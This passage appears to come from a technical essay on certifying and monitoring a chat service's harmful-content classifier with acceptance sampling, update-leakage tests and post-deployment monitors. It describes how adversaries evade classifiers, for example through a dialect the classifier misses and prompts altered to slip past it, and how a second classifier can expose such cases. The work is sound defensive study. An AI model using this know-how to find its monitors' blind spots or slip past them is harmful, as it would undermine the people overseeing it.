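At the chat service, 11.5% of traffic is 115,000 exchanges a day, while all traffic normally includes only 100 harmful exchanges a day. Suppose a new kind of harm that the classifier always misses raises that number to 1,000. Misses would rise from 5 a day to about 905, but the new cases would make up only 0.09% of traffic. Neither study tested a monitor on a change that small.

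The service has far more data than the simulations. If doubtful-looking exchanges normally make up 1% of its traffic, it gets 10,000 a day, and that number varies by chance by only about 100. An extra 900 would stand out if nothing else changed, but a news event or the start of a school term could easily change the number by that much, and some of the new cases may not look doubtful.

False alarms also increase with volume. If each clean run were about as long as a campaign, roughly 21,000 items, the chat service would complete 48 runs a day and have about seven false alarms. To reduce them, it would have to raise the alarm limit, which would make the monitor less sensitive.

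The best response to an alarm is to collect labels. When one occurs, Sandoval and Topcu label up to four batches of 300 items and update the probes. They accept an update if, compared with before the change, the share of harmful items caught has fallen by at most 5 percentage points and the share of harmless items wrongly blocked has risen by at most 5 points. An update passed in 79 of 100 episodes, after a median of 600 labels. These tolerances are much too loose for the chat service, where a 5-point rise in false flags would mean 50,000 more a day. After an alarm, the service should run its ordinary sampling plans on cases from the new traffic.

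A service needs labelled samples at fixed times as well as after alarms, because a classifier may be failing even when the monitor raises no alarm. When Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another and recalibrated the monitor each time, two of the later categories set off no alarm. Nobody labelled samples in response, so there was no way to tell whether the classifier was handling those two categories properly.

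### When a new version is a new lot

ISO intends its main sampling standard, ISO 2859-1, for a continuing series of lots that one producer makes with one process. A retrained classifier comes from a new process, so its decisions belong to a new lot. The same is true after a change to the score threshold, or to the written instructions of a guard built on a language model. An update to the guarded model also matters if the classifier reads that model's answers, because the update changes the classifier's inputs.

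A full retest after every small patch would use up secret harmful cases quickly. Regulators have a similar problem with medical devices and other AI products, and both the EU AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration make some allowance for changes that a developer declared in advance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to check that an update changed decisions only where the developer said it would:

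1. Before training, the developer defines the region of inputs that the update is meant to affect and publishes a cryptographic hash of the definition, so that nobody can redraw the region later.
2. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same traffic.
3. Every input outside the region on which the two versions decide differently counts as leakage.
4. An anytime-valid test certifies the update once the leakage rate is shown to be below a tolerance.

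The method needs no labels because it only compares the two versions with each other. If the versions never disagree outside the region, the operator can certify a leakage rate below 2% with 95% confidence after 451 inputs. A test designed for a single tolerance fixed in advance needs only 172. If the true leakage rate is half the tolerance, the first test needs about 2,300 inputs and the second about 1,100.

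Few ordinary updates would have passed. Usama and Qadir trained language models on narrow tasks and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. In the updates that taught a subject or a labelling rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. One model trained on medical questions changed 9.9% of its answers to other questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, which hid that 7.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. Training the new version to imitate the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts cut leakage by a factor of three to seven in such updates, and most of the resulting models could be certified at 5%.

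The method suits classifier verdicts but doesn't work for open-ended chat, where rerunning an unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of answers. On multiple-choice questions, the same kind of rerun changed 0.4% to 1.2% of decisions, so no one can certify a rate of changed decisions below that level.

Even so, the chat service would learn almost nothing about misses from a low leakage rate over all traffic. A 2% tolerance allows 20,000 changed decisions a day, and the service has only 100 harmful exchanges. An average can also hide damage to a subgroup. One update in the study changed 5.3% of decisions outside its region but about 90% of those in one group of closely related questions. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each group that matters, which for a safety classifier includes the harmful cases.

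The chat service has a cheap supply of them, because its reviewers confirm about 95 harmful exchanges a day among the flagged ones. These can't measure the miss rate, since the old version caught them all, but they do show whether the new version has lost any catches:

$$\text{new miss rate} \le \text{old miss rate} + \text{share of old catches that the new version loses}.$$

Suppose the old version missed 2 of 132 harmful cases, which puts its miss rate below 4.0% with 90% confidence. If the new version catches all 300 confirmed harmful exchanges, drawn from separate sessions and kept out of its training, the share of harmful cases it newly misses is below 1% with 95% confidence. The new miss rate is then below about 5% with at least 85% confidence, which is enough for one small patch. A second patch would raise the bound to about 6%, above the rejectable level, so the service would need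 a full test. The leakage bounds of Usama and Qadir add up in the same way, and at 5% per update they become useless after about 20 updates.

### People who search for misses

Suppose 1% of harmful exchanges are in one particular dialect, and the classifier misses all of these and catches every other harmful exchange. Its miss rate is 1%, so it passes the plan (132, 3) about 96% of the time, and one harmful exchange a day gets through. Then people learn that the dialect works, and half of those who send other harmful requests switch to it. The miss rate rises to about 50%, although the classifier hasn't changed and the test result was correct.

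If sampling puts an upper bound of 5% on a classifier's average miss rate, the classifier could still miss every case of a type that makes up less than 5% of harmful cases. A larger sample lowers that bound, but no sample of past traffic covers types of cases invented later. Random sampling therefore gives no bound on the miss rate against someone who searches for misses and repeats what works.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a general result of this kind. It concerns an adversary who does nothing during the test and acts only once the certificate has been issued. The test results are then exactly what they would be without an adversary, so making the test stricter, longer or more random can't reveal one. If nobody inspects the system afterwards or can withdraw the certificate, the expected number of extra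 failures in the worst case is at least

$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma),$$

where H is the number of later cases, p the ordinary failure rate, v the failure rate that the adversary can cause, and 1 − γ the probability that the test passes a system nobody is attacking. For the chat service, H is 36,500 harmful exchanges a year. If the ordinary miss rate is 1% and an adversary could raise it to 50%, the plan (132, 3) leaves room for about 17,000 extra misses. The only way to lower this number by changing the test alone is to fail more good classifiers.

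Monitoring after deployment helps, provided an alarm permanently stops the system. Singh describes a monitor under which the number of failures above a chosen reference rate grows only in rough proportion to the square root of the number of cases, whatever the adversary does. With a reference rate of 1% and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the limit for the same year is about 830 misses instead of 17,000. In simulated deployments of AI agents, the monitor reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, partly because stopped agents carried out only about half of their tasks. But the monitor has to detect every failure. The chat service can detect a miss only if somebody labels the exchange, so its protection would be weaker.

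The sampling certificate still bounds the rate of ordinary failures, where people write harmful requests without studying the classifier. It also bounds the rate of false flags, because people with harmless requests have no reason to look for wordings that get them blocked.

Adversarial testing has to cover the rest. Testers need to search for types of case that the classifier consistently misses and report how much effort each took to find, as the tests of Constitutional Classifiers did. When they find one, the developer should fix the failure and the service should give that type its own sampling plan. The search has to continue after release because outsiders will keep searching too.

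A second classifier can help find such cases in live traffic. In another of Leong's experiments, 49 harmful prompts got past the classifier they had been altered to mislead. Comparing that classifier's scores with Llama Guard 3's exposed 37 of the 49, and comparing them with a different classifier's exposed 46. This helps less if the attacker can also work against the second classifier. In a separate experiment with two closely related classifiers, 6 of 13 prompts got past both. The service should therefore keep the identity of its second classifier secret.

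### Sampling flagged and unflagged traffic

The chat service can easily track false flags because its reviewers can count them every day, and random variation usually changes the daily count by less than 50 in either direction. A service without reviewers can rerun the plan (4,640, 5) on fresh traffic every month.

Misses are among the 30 million exchanges a month that the classifier lets through. At the rejectable level there are 150 of them, and at the acceptable level 30. Suppose a slower and more expensive model ranks the unflagged exchanges, and two thirds of the misses are among the 20,000 most suspicious. (This is a much sharper ranking than in the earlier example of weighted sampling.) If the judge labels a random 2,000 of these 20,000, we would expect 10 misses at the rejectable level and 2 at the acceptable level. The service can then use a monthly limit of 5:

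| Inspection | Labels a month | Misses allowed | Passes at a 1% miss rate | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,000 | 5 | 98% | 45% | 7% |
| Tightened | 4,000 | 8 | 98% | 16% | 0.2% |

At a minute per label, the normal check takes about 33 hours a month. Its weak point is the assumption that two thirds of the misses are among the second model's top 20,000. If only one third are, a classifier with a 5% miss rate passes 62% of the time. The service can test the assumption by mixing harmful cases that the classifier missed in retired test sets into the traffic and counting how many the second model ranks in the top 20,000. The share will probably be lower for new kinds of harm, so the monthly check can reveal a bad classifier but shouldn't replace a full test.

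### Switching between levels of inspection

ISO 2859-1 has three main levels of inspection and adjusts them to the producer's record. The table combines the rules from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a help page for testing software:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 lots fail out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 lots in a row pass |
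| Tightened | No further inspection | 5 lots fail |
| Normal | Reduced | The switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 lot fails, or production becomes irregular |

The switching score measures how long lots have been passing. Under single sampling plans that allow at most one error, each lot that passes adds 2 points and a failure resets the score to zero, so reaching reduced inspection takes 15 passes in a row. The 2026 edition added a step beyond this, skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots. These rules apply to a series of lots. A separate standard, ISO 2859-2, covers isolated lots, and the first test of a new classifier version is closer to that case.

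The rules are too slow for a safety classifier. If each month counts as a lot and the miss rate jumps to 5%, the service would take about two months to reach tightened inspection and another five to stop. By then the classifier would have missed more than 1,000 harmful exchanges. This delay does less damage in a factory, because the buyer rejects the lots that fail in the meantime, whereas a classifier's decisions have already taken effect when the monthly check fails.

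The chat service should therefore move to tightened inspection and run a full test after a single failed check. A classifier with a 1% miss rate fails the normal check in about 1.7% of months, so the service would run an unnecessary full test in roughly one year out of six, which seems acceptable. The rule for returning to normal inspection can stay the same, since a classifier with a 3% miss rate would almost never pass the tightened check five times in a row.

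Reduced inspection is a poor way to check for misses. Fifteen good months are evidence of a stable process, but they don't make it less likely that somebody will find a new way past the classifier the next month. The service could reasonably use reduced inspection for routine work, such as rechecking a sample of the reviewers' verdicts.

After a failed month, the service can also review the stored exchanges. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a tianpan.co blog post about code written by AI agents, recommends that people review the whole batch when a sample fails. For the chat service, this would mean labelling the other 18,000 suspicious exchanges, about 300 hours of work. The review can't undo the harm, but it may identify the users responsible and the kinds of case that got through.

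### How long old results count

Test results become less relevant as they age. ISO's draft report on prior information includes a Bayesian method for series of lots that gives older data less weight. A simple version for the chat service would halve the weight of each result every three months. A test of 132 harmful cases would then count as 66 cases after three months and about 8 after a year. Eight cases would be too few to rule out a miss rate of 20%, even if the classifier had caught them all.

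Downweighting older results works for slow changes but can hide sudden ones. Suppose the service tests 132 new harmful cases every three months, and the earlier results, after weighting, count as another 132 cases. If the miss rate jumps from 1% to 10%, the new sample will contain about 13 misses and the old results about 1, so the combined estimate is only 5.5%. The decision to withdraw a certificate should therefore depend on the newest sample alone. Older results can make the published estimate more precise as long as the new ones agree with them.

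### A schedule for the chat service

| When | Check | Limit | If the classifier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new version goes live | 132 harmful and 4,640 harmless cases | 3 misses, 5 false flags | Keep the previous version |
| Before a small patch | 300 confirmed harmful exchanges that the old version caught | None lost, and only one such patch between full tests | Run the full test |
| Every day | Reviewers' count of false flags | 2,000, averaged over a week | Suspend the certificate and adjust the classifier |
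| Every month | 2,000 suspicious unflagged exchanges | 5 misses | Run the full test within a week and tighten inspection |
| Every three months | Full test on fresh cases | As for a new version | Withdraw the certificate |
| Every three months, and after each update | Search by adversarial testers | No type of case that gets through consistently | Fix the weakness and test that type separately |

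The full tests use 528 fresh harmful cases a year, more than any other part of the schedule. If a version fails and the developer resubmits it, the stricter plans for repeated attempts apply.

Some events should void the certificate immediately. They include a new score threshold, an update to a guarded model whose answers the classifier reads, and a new product feature that brings in traffic the test didn't cover, such as another language or file uploads. A change to the written definition of harm also voids it, because the judge would now label some of the old test cases differently. A shift alarm doesn't void the certificate, since most such alarms will be false, but the service should label a sample within days of the alarm.

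Before deployment, the service should also decide who can withdraw the certificate and what will replace the classifier if they do. An earlier version is a suitable replacement only if it still passes on current traffic.
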